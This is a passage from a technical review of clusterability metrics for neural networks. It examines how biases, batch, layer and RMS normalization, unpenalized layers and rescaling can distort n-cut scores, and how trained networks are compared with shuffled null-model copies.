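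Batch normalization adds similar parameters. It takes each channel's total, subtracts the channel's average over a batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trained only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in image classifiers whose other weights stayed random. In a 110-layer network, this meant training 0.48% of the parameters. The network reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 93.3% when all parameters were trained. An 866-layer network reached 82% with only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ trained.

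The position of these parameters matters as well as their number. When Frankle and colleagues instead trained two randomly chosen weights per channel, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 percentage points lower. This is partly because $\gamma$ can switch off a whole channel. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the learned $\gamma$ values were below 0.01 in magnitude, and setting them to zero didn't reduce accuracy.

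The result doesn't hold for every architecture. *Partial transfusion* (2021) reports that training the batch normalization parameters of EfficientNetB3, a randomly weighted image network, failed on some datasets because the network's outputs were mostly saturated. Training worked once the normalization layers used statistics from the current batch.

These experiments show what biases and scales can do when nothing else is trained. In an ordinary network the weights are trained too, and biases probably contribute much less. When Frankle and colleagues trained all parameters, only about 4% of the scales in the 110-layer network were below 0.01. For clusterability, the experiments show only that two networks with the same weight graph can compute entirely different functions and have different functional groups.

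### A bias that defeats the weight normalization

To prevent rescaling, Filan and colleagues fix the length of the vector formed by a hidden neuron's incoming weights and its bias. A large bias can take up most of that length and leave the weights small. In the two-input network, let $b$ be at least 2, so that both hidden neurons are always active, and let the output layer subtract $b$ again:

$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+b) - b = x_1+x_2, \qquad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+b) - b = x_1-x_2.$$

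The function is the same for every such $b$. Each hidden neuron has two incoming weights of size 1 and a bias of $b$, so the length of its vector is $\sqrt{2+b^2}$. The algorithm multiplies the vector by $\sqrt2/\sqrt{2+b^2}$ and the outgoing weight by the inverse. This is exactly the rescaling that the algorithm was meant to undo, with $c^2 = (2+b^2)/2$, and the n-cut becomes

$$\frac{2}{2+c^2} = \frac{4}{6+b^2}.$$

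| Bias b | n-cut, bias included in the length | n-cut, bias left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.667 |
| 14 | 0.020 | 0.667 |

These values come from the formula, not from a training run. Training could move in this direction even though the eigenvalue penalty has no gradient with respect to the biases. The penalty shrinks the incoming weights and enlarges the outgoing ones. As long as the neuron stays active, the output bias can offset the resulting change in the average. Each normalization step then restores the total length, but the bias now makes up a larger share of it, and the process can repeat. Weight decay on the biases would counteract this, but many training setups exempt them.

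The obvious fix is to compute the length from the weights alone and still multiply the bias by the same factor as the weights. In the example, the incoming weights then already have length $\sqrt2$, so the algorithm changes nothing and the n-cut is 0.667 for every $b$. The fix keeps the connection with He initialization, which concerns the weights. If the biases start at zero, it also changes nothing at the start of training. Recomputing the n-cut with this fix for the networks that Filan and colleagues trained with their penalty would show how much of the improvement came from large biases.

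Before applying the repair, one should remove constant neurons, which have no incoming weights and a positive bias, by the exact method described earlier. Their length is now zero, so the algorithm would otherwise clear their outgoing weights and change the function. The repair then also handles the dead neurons from an earlier section that had no incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 50. Their length is also zero, so the algorithm clears that weight. The repair doesn't help with dead neurons that have ordinary incoming weights and a very negative bias, so the earlier check on data is still necessary.

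Always-active neurons are linear, so the network can also mix the inputs in either layer, and no rule about the lengths of weight vectors removes this freedom. Let $h_1 = \sqrt2\,x_1 + b$ and $h_2 = \sqrt2\,x_2 + b$, and let the output layer add them for $y_1$ and subtract them for $y_2$, with weights of size $1/\sqrt2$ and a suitable bias. The outputs are again $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and each hidden neuron's incoming weights have length $\sqrt2$. Each cluster now has cut weight $\sqrt2$ and volume $4\sqrt2$, so the n-cut is 0.5 instead of 0.667. The share of path products that stays within one cluster is 1/2 in both versions for every $b$, which further supports scores built on paths.

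### Scales in normalization layers

Batch normalization makes weights easier to shrink than a ReLU does. Dividing a channel's incoming weights by 30 also divides its average and standard deviation by 30, so the normalized value stays the same and the outgoing weights don't have to compensate. The only limit is a small constant, often 0.00001, which implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. For a channel with variance 1, dividing the weights by 30 lowers the normalized value by less than half a percent, and $\gamma$ can make up the difference.

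This would make any penalty on the absolute size of the weights between clusters ineffective. In a network with 1,000 units of crossing weight, a penalty of 0.01 per unit would fall from 10 to 0.33, although the network would compute almost exactly what it did before.

Uniform shrinking doesn't change scores that divide by the total weight, but batch normalization also lets each channel be rescaled separately. In the earlier example, hidden neuron A has clean incoming weights, while half of hidden neuron B's squared incoming weight comes from the other cluster. If batch normalization follows the first matrix, multiplying A's incoming weights by 3 and dividing B's by 3 raises $C$ for that matrix from 0.75 to 0.994 and leaves the outgoing matrix unchanged.

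In convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues remove this freedom by folding the scale into the graph. If batch normalization separates two convolutional layers, they replace each weight $w$ by

$$w_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\gamma\,w}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the channel's running standard deviation, and take the edge weight from the result. When $w$ shrinks, $\sigma$ shrinks with it, and the effective weight stays the same. In the example, $C$ returns to 0.75. Folding also makes the edges of a switched-off channel nearly vanish, because its $\gamma$ is close to zero. The standard deviation depends on the data, so this is the one place where information about activations enters their graph. The shift $\beta$ stays outside it, like any other bias.

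The incoming weights still need to be normalized after folding, because one can divide $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by $c$ and multiply the outgoing weights by $c$, which changes the effective weights. A penalty therefore has to act on the folded weights and also control their length.

Transformers use layer normalization instead. For a vector $x$ with $H$ coordinates, it computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac1H\sum_h x_h, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1H\sum_h (x_h-\mu)^2+\epsilon},$$

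with the average and standard deviation taken over the coordinates of a single vector. RMS normalization leaves out the subtraction of $\mu$, so it divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain that one can fold $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the neighbouring layers, but that the division by $\sigma$ has to happen when the network runs.

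If $\gamma$ is not folded into the next weight matrix, a network can also use it to raise $C$. Multiplying one entry of $\gamma$ and the matching entry of $\beta$ by 3, and dividing the weights applied to this coordinate by 3, leaves the function unchanged. A network can therefore enlarge the weights of coordinates that connect mostly within one cluster and shrink the weights of the others. This rescaling happens before the activation function, so it is exact for any activation. It applies to the input matrices of the MLP layers in GPT-2 and Pythia, even though the GELU activation prevents exact rescaling of the hidden neurons. Golechha and colleagues penalize these matrices, and their training procedure does not fold in the normalization scales. Computing $C$ on the folded matrices would show whether this contributed to their scores.

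Gao and colleagues chose RMS normalization for their weight-sparse transformers partly because folding a nonzero scale into the weights doesn't change how many of them are nonzero, whereas folding in the subtraction of the average does. Most of their models have a width of 2,048. In these, a neuron that reads one coordinate would instead read that coordinate minus 1/2,048 of the sum of all the coordinates, so one nonzero weight would become 2,048. They also wanted a value of zero in the model's main vector to keep a special meaning, which it would lose if the average were subtracted.

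### Coupling through a shared denominator

Folding can't remove a more serious problem. Layer and RMS normalization divide every coordinate by a quantity that depends on all of them, so clusters influence each other without any weight between them. With two clusters of one coordinate each, the first output of RMS normalization is

$$\frac{u_1}{\sqrt{(u_1^2+u_2^2)/2}}.$$

When $u_1 = 1$, this output is 1 if $u_2 = 1$ and 0.2 if $u_2 = 7$. Setting $u_2$ to zero to study the first cluster alone gives 1.41. The graph has no edge between the clusters, so its n-cut is 0 and $C$ is 1.

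The influence can also carry usable information. If the first cluster always holds $u_1$ at 1 and its normalized output is $r$, then $u_2^2 = 2/r^2 - 1$. An output of 0.2 gives 49, so the first cluster can recover that $u_2$ was either 7 or −7, but not which. With more coordinates, it can recover only the sum of the squares of the coordinates outside it. Each normalization layer passes one number to all clusters for each input vector. This is much less than a weight matrix can carry, but a network trained to reduce its crossing weights could learn to use it.

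The size of the effect depends on the removed component's share of the vector's sum of squares. If four clusters contribute equally, removing one multiplies the outputs of the other three by $1/\sqrt{0.75}$, an increase of 15%. Removing a component that contributes 1% increases the remaining outputs by only 0.5%.

Researchers met this effect in language models while studying self-repair, in which later parts of a model seem to compensate after someone removes an attention head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attribute possibly 30% of the repair of a head's direct effect to the normalization factor alone. The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit, or raw score, of the correct next token. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, the logit changes by

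$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. The first term amplifies what all the other components contribute. Suppose the logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the other components gain 0.3 and the loss itself grows by 0.01. A change of 2% in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution.

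They ablated one late head in Pythia-160M over a million tokens and looked at the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text shrank the divisor ($S/S' > 1$) on 91% of these tokens, and replacing it with zero shrank the divisor on all of them. They suggest that a head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The same mechanism applies to RMS normalization.

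Baroni and colleagues also measured the coupling by comparing each GPT-2 Small attention head's true direct effect through the final normalization layer with an estimate that holds the divisor fixed. The average error was 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model without layer normalization, it was exactly zero. An estimate of a head's contribution that is read from the weights and treats normalization as a fixed scale can therefore be wrong by about half. Attribution patching, another common approximation, did not become significantly more accurate when layer normalization was removed, so the shared divisor isn't responsible for every such error.

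*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components, which take over when the main ones are removed. It records the normalization statistics of the intact GPT-2 Small and reuses them in the ablated model, so that the normalization divisor can't change. This improved the detection score for known backups from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 would be perfect separation from other components. So changes in the divisor add a diffuse background effect that makes specific dependencies harder to see, but they don't create the specific backups.

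Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is a gain already present before any ablation. Across four language models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they identified responded in proportion to the strength of the intervention, as this account predicts. They studied neurons and directions, not normalization, but the shared divisor fits the same description because it couples the clusters on every input, even when none is ablated.

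### Removing or dividing the shared denominator

A network designed for separation could do without layer normalization. Heimersheim removed it from GPT-2 Small by fine-tuning on 500 million tokens (*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, 2024). Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the divisor with a constant in one normalization layer at a time and trained briefly after each step, because removing them all at once broke the model. On filtered text, the final loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's, and longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

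The largest model failed more seriously. On unfiltered text its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although its median loss was close to normal. A few sequences with unusual tokens raised the average. Without a divisor that adapts to each input, nothing limits the effect of extreme activations. One could remove normalization first and then train for clusterability, but these experiments don't show whether the model would stay stable during that training.

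Another control is to normalize each cluster separately, using only the root mean square of its own coordinates. If the first cluster contains the values 3 and 4, its outputs are then always 0.85 and 1.13. With a shared divisor, its outputs also depend on the other cluster's sum of squares. They are still 0.85 and 1.13 if the other cluster also contains 3 and 4, but fall to 0.12 and 0.16 if it contains 30 and 40.

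Separate divisors remove differences in overall size between clusters. If the other cluster contains 0.003 and 0.004, normalizing it alone also gives 0.85 and 1.13, apart from the effect of the small constant under the root. A cluster that is nearly inactive on some input therefore ends up with activations as large as the rest. The network can learn one fixed scale per cluster, but it can no longer make a cluster's activations larger overall on the inputs where that cluster matters more. A larger constant under the root would limit the amplification. Very small clusters don't work at all, because normalizing a single coordinate leaves only its sign. The method also needs clusters fixed in advance, as in the work of Golechha and colleagues, since a spectral algorithm can reassign neurons during training.

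| Normalization | Divides by | Couples clusters when the network runs |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | A stored constant for each channel | No |
| Layer or RMS | A statistic of all coordinates | Yes |
| RMS for each cluster | A statistic of the cluster's own coordinates | No |
| Constant divisor (Baroni and colleagues) | One stored constant | No, apart from subtracting the average |

Subtracting the average also links all the coordinates, but this step is linear, so folding turns it into ordinary crossing weights that appear in the graph. Batch normalization avoids the coupling when it uses stored statistics, but Baroni and colleagues note that it performs worse than layer normalization in language models.

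The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues keep the shared normalization divisor. Every component that writes to the model's main vector changes the scale of what all later components read, however few weights are nonzero. Sparse connections alone therefore don't make two circuits independent, though the circuits may still be easy to understand because the scale may vary little on a given task.

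### Layers outside the objective

An objective that covers only some weight matrices leaves the others free to mix the clusters. The two-input network shows how little this takes. Insert an unpenalized layer that computes

$$u_1 = x_1+x_2, \qquad u_2 = x_1-x_2,$$

and let the penalized layers compute $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(u_1)$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(u_2)$, $y_1 = h_1$ and $y_2 = h_2$. The network has the same function as the original with no bias. Both penalized matrices now have $C = 1$, where the original had 1/2 and 1, and the n-cut of the penalized part is 0. Each output depends on both inputs exactly as before.

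In the CIFAR-10 network of Golechha and colleagues, most of the parameters lie outside the clustered part. A convolutional layer turns the image into 4,096 numbers, a dense layer reduces these to 64, and a second dense layer connects 64 neurons to another 64. They cluster this second dense layer, which has 4,096 weights. The first dense layer has 262,144 weights, or 97% of the 271,424 parameters they report (the layers they list add up to 267,312). They also write that 1,024 connections run between the clusters, but with four equal clusters, 1,024 run inside the clusters and 3,072 run between them. Even so, those 3,072 weights make up only about 1% of the network.

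The large dense layer gives every cluster access to every feature of the image, and it can also make the clustered layer look perfectly modular by duplicating features across clusters. Suppose the task needs only 16 distinct features from the first dense layer. With 64 neurons, that layer can compute all 16 features four times, once in each cluster. Every neuron in the second dense layer can then get its inputs from its own cluster, so the weights between clusters can all be zero, and the network computes exactly the same function as one with 16 shared features. This reasoning shows that such a solution is possible, but the published results don't show that training produced it.

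Copying satisfies part of what functional separation requires, because the clusters in the second dense layer no longer depend on one another's activations. But deleting one cluster to remove a subject would leave the same features in the other three. Copies are easy to look for, since they would be pairs of neurons in different clusters with almost identical activations on every input. Many such pairs would suggest that much of the high $C$ is due to the unpenalized layer.

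In GPT-2 and Pythia, Golechha and colleagues penalize only the input and output matrices of the MLP layers, not the attention weights. GPT-2 Small has about 28 million attention weights, compared with 57 million weights in the penalized matrices. Because a token can attend to itself, an attention layer can take one MLP cluster's output and move it to another cluster's coordinates before the next MLP layer reads it. A high $C$ in every MLP matrix therefore doesn't imply that information stays in one cluster from one layer to the next.

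Their smaller experiments rule out some of these routes. The digit MLP and the CIFAR-10 network have no biases, so a large bias can't explain their scores. The transformer they trained on modular addition has no layer normalization, and they report making every component completely clusterable while the model solved the task. This result is the hardest of theirs to explain by an omitted path. GPT-2 and Pythia have biases, layer normalization and unpenalized attention, so evidence that the small models separate function doesn't carry over to them.

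Filan and colleagues include every weight matrix of an MLP in the graph and apply their penalty to all of them. Their graphs of convolutional networks leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end, so the n-cut describes only the middle of the network. In their small convolutional network, the graph covers 73,728 weights, while the first fully connected layer alone has either about 205,000 or about 401,000, depending on how the convolutions treat the edges of the image.

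The simplest approach is to penalize every matrix, and to include attention through the products of its value and output matrices, as discussed earlier. But some mixing is legitimate: a classifier has to combine evidence from the whole image somewhere, and forbidding this would probably reduce accuracy. Gao and colleagues handle a similar need openly by giving their sparse language models one dense table. The table adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common word pairs. Its input and output are explicit, and anyone studying a circuit can subtract its contribution.

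The same approach would suit clustered networks. A researcher could name the shared layers, report what fraction of the parameters they contain, and claim separation only for the weights between them. For the CIFAR-10 network, the claim would cover one matrix with 1.5% of the parameters.

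## Comparing a trained network with shuffled copies of itself

Each control described so far targets one way of gaining a good score. A more general check compares a trained network with copies of itself whose weights have been randomly shuffled. Filan and colleagues call the result relative clusterability, as opposed to the absolute clusterability that the n-cut measures. If the copies score as well as the network, the way training arranged the weights hasn't made the network any easier to divide.

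### The procedure

For an MLP, the entries of each weight matrix are shuffled at random and the result is turned into a graph. The same clustering algorithm is then run on this graph to compute the n-cut, and the whole process is repeated 50 times. For convolutional networks, the graph is built first, and then the edge weights between channels are shuffled.

Two numbers summarize the comparison. If $r$ of the $n$ copies have an n-cut at least as low as the network's, the p-value is

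$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

With 50 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.0196, which a network gets when its n-cut is lower than every copy's. The formula adds 1 because a network whose weights were already in random order would be one more shuffle, equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks. The Z-score is the network's n-cut minus the average n-cut of the copies, divided by the copies' standard deviation. A negative Z-score means the network is more clusterable than the average copy.

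Neither number measures the size of the difference. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two of the downloaded image classifiers, both beat all 100 of their copies. ResNet-18 scored 7.90 against an average of 8.51, a gap of 0.61, and its Z-score is about −2. ResNet-50's gap was only a tenth as large, but its copies' scores varied so little that its Z-score is roughly −60. *Community detection in networks* (2016), a user guide, adds that the scores of random graphs don't follow a bell curve and that Z-scores depend on network size. The gap itself is easier to interpret. For ResNet-50, dividing it by the 12 clusters gives half a percentage point of a typical cluster's edge weight.

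### What the distribution of weights can do alone

Shuffling keeps the same weight values in each layer, so the comparison removes any gain in clusterability that comes only from those values. Such gains can be large. If a layer has a few heavy weights and many light ones, the n-cut depends mostly on the heavy edges, and a graph with few edges is easy to cut even when those edges are placed at random.

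Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed this for Newman's modularity, which DMoN maximizes, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. One of their examples is a random graph with 200 nodes and about four edges per node. A random division into seven equal groups puts about 8 edges inside each group, but the best division puts about 36 there. The best division therefore keeps 63% of all edges inside groups and has an n-cut of about 2.6, well below the baseline of 6 for seven clusters, even though the graph has no structure. It does so well because there are so many possible divisions that some happen to fit chance patterns in the graph's edges.

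The effect weakens as edges are added. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reviews the proof that the best modularity of a random graph is close to 1 when the average degree $d$ is 1 or less, and falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as $d$ grows. Guimerà and colleagues had estimated a slightly steeper fall. Only the general pattern carries over to an MLP, because any two nodes in these random graphs can share an edge, while an MLP only has edges between adjacent layers.

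L1 regularization penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and leaves most weights near zero, so it should strongly affect the shuffled copies. Each row of the table gives the averages for five MLPs trained on handwritten digits.

| Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
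| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| No regularization, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Unpruned networks trained with L1 have an n-cut of 9.06, but the same weights in random order score 6.50, so the trained arrangement is much harder to divide than a random one. After pruning, the gap is more than 7. Judged by the n-cut alone, L1 would appear to make unpruned networks more clusterable, because it lowers their score from 10.02 to 9.06.

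A likely reason is that the heavy weights gather on a few useful neurons. Suppose a layer of 256 neurons feeds another of 256, and 1,024 of the weights between them are heavy. If those weights join 32 neurons to 32 others, each of these neurons has 32 heavy edges and the block they form is hard to cut. Shuffling spreads the heavy weights over all the neurons, which then have an average of four heavy edges each and form a sparse random graph. This explanation is an inference, and the effect depends on the task. When Filan and colleagues trained MLPs to compute 512 polynomials at once, the networks trained with L1 regularization and pruning scored 6.67, against 8.47 for their shuffled copies.

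All the unregularized networks pass, but by very little. Before pruning, the gap of 0.14 means that the share of edge weight leaving a typical cluster is about 1.2 percentage points lower than in a shuffled copy.

### The eigenvalue penalty

Filan and colleagues also applied the comparison to the networks they trained with a penalty on three eigenvalues of the Laplacian. Each row is an average over ten small MLPs.

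| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Gap | Beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | −0.02 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | +0.79 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | −0.32 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | −0.80 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

They conclude that the penalized networks are "more clusterable both in absolute and relative terms", but the relative claim is wrong for the unpruned networks. The penalty lowered their n-cut by 1.09 and that of their shuffled copies by 1.90. The change in the distribution of weights was therefore more than enough to account for the improvement, and the arrangement of the weights became worse than random.

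One isolated group per network, suggested earlier as an explanation for the drop of 1.09, would not explain why the shuffled copies fell to 8.14. Isolating a pair of neurons changes few weights, so the copies would have stayed near 10. The penalty must therefore have made the weights more uneven throughout the network, whether or not it also isolated some neurons.

After pruning, the claim has some support. The networks' n-cut fell by 1.60 and their shuffled copies' by 1.12, so about 70% of the improvement comes from the distribution of weights. The remaining 0.48 amounts to 4 percentage points of a typical cluster's edge weight. The number of networks that had a lower n-cut than all their copies rose from four to seven, but with ten networks in each group, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The improvement also came with the loss of accuracy described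 earlier. This experiment doesn't establish a modest relative gain for pruned networks, though a larger one might.

### Shuffling only the nonzero weights

The pattern of connections that survive pruning could itself be easy to divide into clusters. To test this, Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the nonzero weights, leaving the zeros in place. If a network is more clusterable than these copies, part of its score comes from how its larger and smaller weights are arranged among the surviving connections.

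They report that a few representative networks were more clusterable than these copies, that the copies were more clusterable than ordinary shuffles, and that dropout made the second difference much larger. The earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, gives figures for every network, using four clusters and 320 copies of each kind. Each row of the table averages these figures over ten pruned networks.

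| Training data | n-cut | Nonzero weights shuffled | All weights shuffled | Beat all copies with zeros in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.00 | 2.07 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Digits, with dropout | 1.84 | 1.90 | 2.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Clothing images | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.99 | 0 of 10 |
| Clothing images, with dropout | 1.73 | 1.79 | 2.02 | 7 of 10 |

The dropout result holds on both datasets. With dropout, the pattern of surviving connections accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap between network and ordinary shuffles on digits, and about three-quarters on clothing images. The other two results are less general. Without dropout, none of the ten clothing networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies that kept the zeros in place, although all ten were more clusterable than their ordinary shuffles. In nine of the ten digit networks without dropout, the surviving connections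 were harder to divide into clusters than a random pattern.

Every p-value in these tables equals $(10m+1)/321$ for some whole number $m$ (for example, 0.003, 0.034 and 0.065). Independent copies would not produce ranks that are always multiples of ten, so the 320 copies were probably 32 different shuffles, each counted ten times. If so, the lowest p-value that 32 shuffles can support is about 0.03, rather than the reported 0.003.

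The earlier version also includes a task on which training made MLPs less clusterable than chance. Ten networks trained without dropout on small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 2.43 before pruning, and each scored worse than all of its shuffled copies, which averaged about 2.25.

### Training on random labels

Gradient descent or pruning might produce relative clusterability whatever a network learns. Filan and colleagues tested this by training networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks couldn't memorize the labels and classified even the training set no better than chance. Before pruning, their n-cuts were about 10.3, in the range of untrained networks. After pruning, the networks trained without dropout averaged 9.34 and their shuffled copies averaged 9.33. None of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all its copies. Training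 for 1,000 epochs instead of 20 made no difference.

With only 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorized every label. They averaged 8.75 after pruning, against 9.15 for their shuffled copies, and all ten passed. Networks with dropout reached an average training accuracy of 21%, and six of ten passed. Gradient descent and pruning therefore don't automatically produce relative clusterability, which in these experiments appeared only in networks that had learned at least some of their training data.

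But passing the comparison can't be evidence that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts. Random labels have no parts that a network could handle separately, yet the gap between the networks that memorized them and their shuffled copies is 0.41, larger than the 0.30 for pruned networks trained on real digits.

Other experiments are more favourable to the measure. Filan and colleagues placed two narrow digit images side by side. They trained some networks on pairs from the same class and others on random pairs, labelled with the last digit of the sum. The second task rewards processing each half separately, and its pruned networks had a gap of 0.72, compared with 0.11 for the first task. With clothing images, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, so the effect may depend on the images.

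### Networks that pass without separate function

Starting with clustered weights is enough to make a trained network score as more clusterable than its shuffled copies. In another experiment, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags before training. They multiplied the starting weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which kept the average weight size unchanged. They then trained the network as usual, without any penalty.

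On digits, these networks scored 8.72 before pruning, and their shuffled copies scored 10.07. After pruning, the networks scored 5.75 and the copies 9.20. All of the networks passed, with no loss of accuracy. Pruning probably helped so much because it deletes the smallest weights first. It keeps 10% of the weights, and about 10% of the weights between hidden layers join neurons with the same tag, so these same-tag weights could make up most of those that remain.

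The gap of 3.45 is more than four times the gap the eigenvalue penalty achieved in its smaller networks. But the tags were random, so the clusters reflect a choice made before training. The inputs had no tags, so every cluster could still receive input from every pixel. The result shows that training and pruning preserve a clustered arrangement of weights, but not whether the clusters compute separate things. The method also did little for convolutional networks, none of which was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies after pruning.

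A network can also pass this test because it contains small isolated groups of neurons. By the earlier calculation, a uniform network with three isolated pairs of neurons has an n-cut of about 8 for 12 clusters. Shuffling scatters the zero weights that isolate the pairs, so every copy would have a clearly higher n-cut, about 10. The runs that Filan and colleagues discarded for having near-zero n-cuts would probably have passed too. Idle neurons and small isolated groups therefore have to be removed before the comparison.

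Rescaling can change the outcome without changing the function. Consider a constructed network with 64 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 64 outputs. All weights in the first matrix have size 1. In the second, four blocks of 16 by 16 weights also have size 1, and the rest are zero. Each output depends on all 64 inputs. Dividing the hidden neurons' incoming weights by $c$ and multiplying their outgoing weights by $c$ gives an n-cut for the four blocks of

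$$\frac{12}{4+c^2}.$$

At $c = 10$, the network's n-cut is 0.12. Shuffling destroys the blocks in the second matrix, and the copies have an n-cut of about 1.7 or higher, as estimated from the eigenvalues, so the network passes by a wide margin. At $c = 1/10$, the first matrix dominates, and the network and its copies all score about 3. After strong rescaling, the comparison mostly reflects the layers with the largest weights. Shuffling within a matrix can't correct for this because it keeps the matrix's total weight the same.

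The remedy is to normalize each hidden neuron's incoming weights first, and to do the same for every copy, since shuffling changes the lengths of these weight vectors again. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* also analyses each layer with its own Laplacian, so a layer with large weights can't dominate the others.

### Choosing what to keep fixed

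Shuffling also destroys structure that has nothing to do with clusters. For example, the weights of the dark border pixels in digit images may differ in size from the rest. Shuffling spreads these weights over all the pixels, which can change the n-cut even if the network has no clusters. The shuffled copies come from a null model, a rule for generating comparison graphs that keeps some properties and randomizes others.

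| Null model | Keeps | Randomizes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all weights in a layer | The layer's list of weights | Which neurons connect, and each neuron's total weight |
| Shuffle nonzero weights only | The list, and which neurons connect | Each neuron's total weight |
| Rewire with fixed degrees | Each neuron's number of edges | Which neurons connect |
| Randomize directions at fixed length | The norm of each neuron's weights | The individual weights |

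The choice of shuffle can change the conclusion. In the earlier example, 1,024 heavy weights join each of 32 neurons to each of 32 others, and an ordinary shuffle makes the layer look much less clusterable than chance. But if we consider only the heavy edges and keep the number at each neuron fixed, no other arrangement is possible, so the layer is exactly as clusterable as its null model predicts.

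Newman's modularity has a built-in null model because it subtracts the share of edges expected from the degrees. But that expected share is an average for one given division, while an algorithm searches for the best division. McDiarmid and Skerman warn that comparing a division found by search with a random division of the same graph is likely to give a false positive. Filan and colleagues avoid this error by clustering each shuffled copy anew. Golechha and colleagues use fixed blocks, so there is no search. Shuffling then only returns the within-cluster share $C$ to its random value, so the comparison adds no information beyond the score.

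Even a suitable null model only rules out the explanation it represents. Bagrow (2012), in *Communities and bottlenecks*, studied trees, which have no densely connected groups because they contain just enough edges to stay connected. He divided a regular tree into its main branches, and every branch passed a significance test that kept the nodes' degrees fixed. The single edge joining each branch to the rest of the tree was enough for it to pass. Conversely, a network of mathematicians and their students had a modularity of 0.95, but only about 2.4% of its communities were significant. Bagrow points out that passing or failing the test doesn't determine whether a community is meaningful.

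The test Bagrow used comes from *Statistical significance of communities in networks* (2009), which assesses each community separately against the best result expected by chance. Testing each community separately would suit networks trained for clusterability, because a single score for all 12 clusters can't show whether one isolated group accounts for the whole gap between the trained network and its shuffled copies.

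Recent work uses several of these null models. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) compares graph measures of trained networks with those of randomly permuted weight matrices. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) shuffles only the nonzero weights of networks based on maps of brain wiring. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies how individual neurons specialize, and randomizes the direction of each neuron's weight vector while preserving its norm. The randomized networks had almost no specialized neurons, so uneven norms couldn't explain those in the trained networks. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) preserves each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing edges, and lists what this leaves uncontrolled, including local clustering, spatial layout and the network's eigenvalues.

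*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) makes two recommendations that would also improve tests of clusterability. The first is to report the effects of wiring and weight placement separately instead of combining them in one Z-score. In the pruned clothing networks with dropout, the surviving connections account for about 0.22 of the gap, and the placement of weights on them accounts for about 0.07. The second is to run the same comparison on a matched graph that should lack the property being tested. An artificial graph with short paths and tightly linked neighbourhoods differed from its null model by as much as the wiring of newborn brains differed from its own. For clusterability, the networks that memorized random labels could serve as the matched comparison, and their gap was larger than that of the networks trained on real digits.

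## Testing whether separated weights mean separated function

Comparing a network with shuffled copies doesn't involve running the network, so the comparison can't detect whether clusters depend on one another. Tests of function run the network on data, and most change one cluster and measure the effect.

### Keeping one cluster on and switching one off

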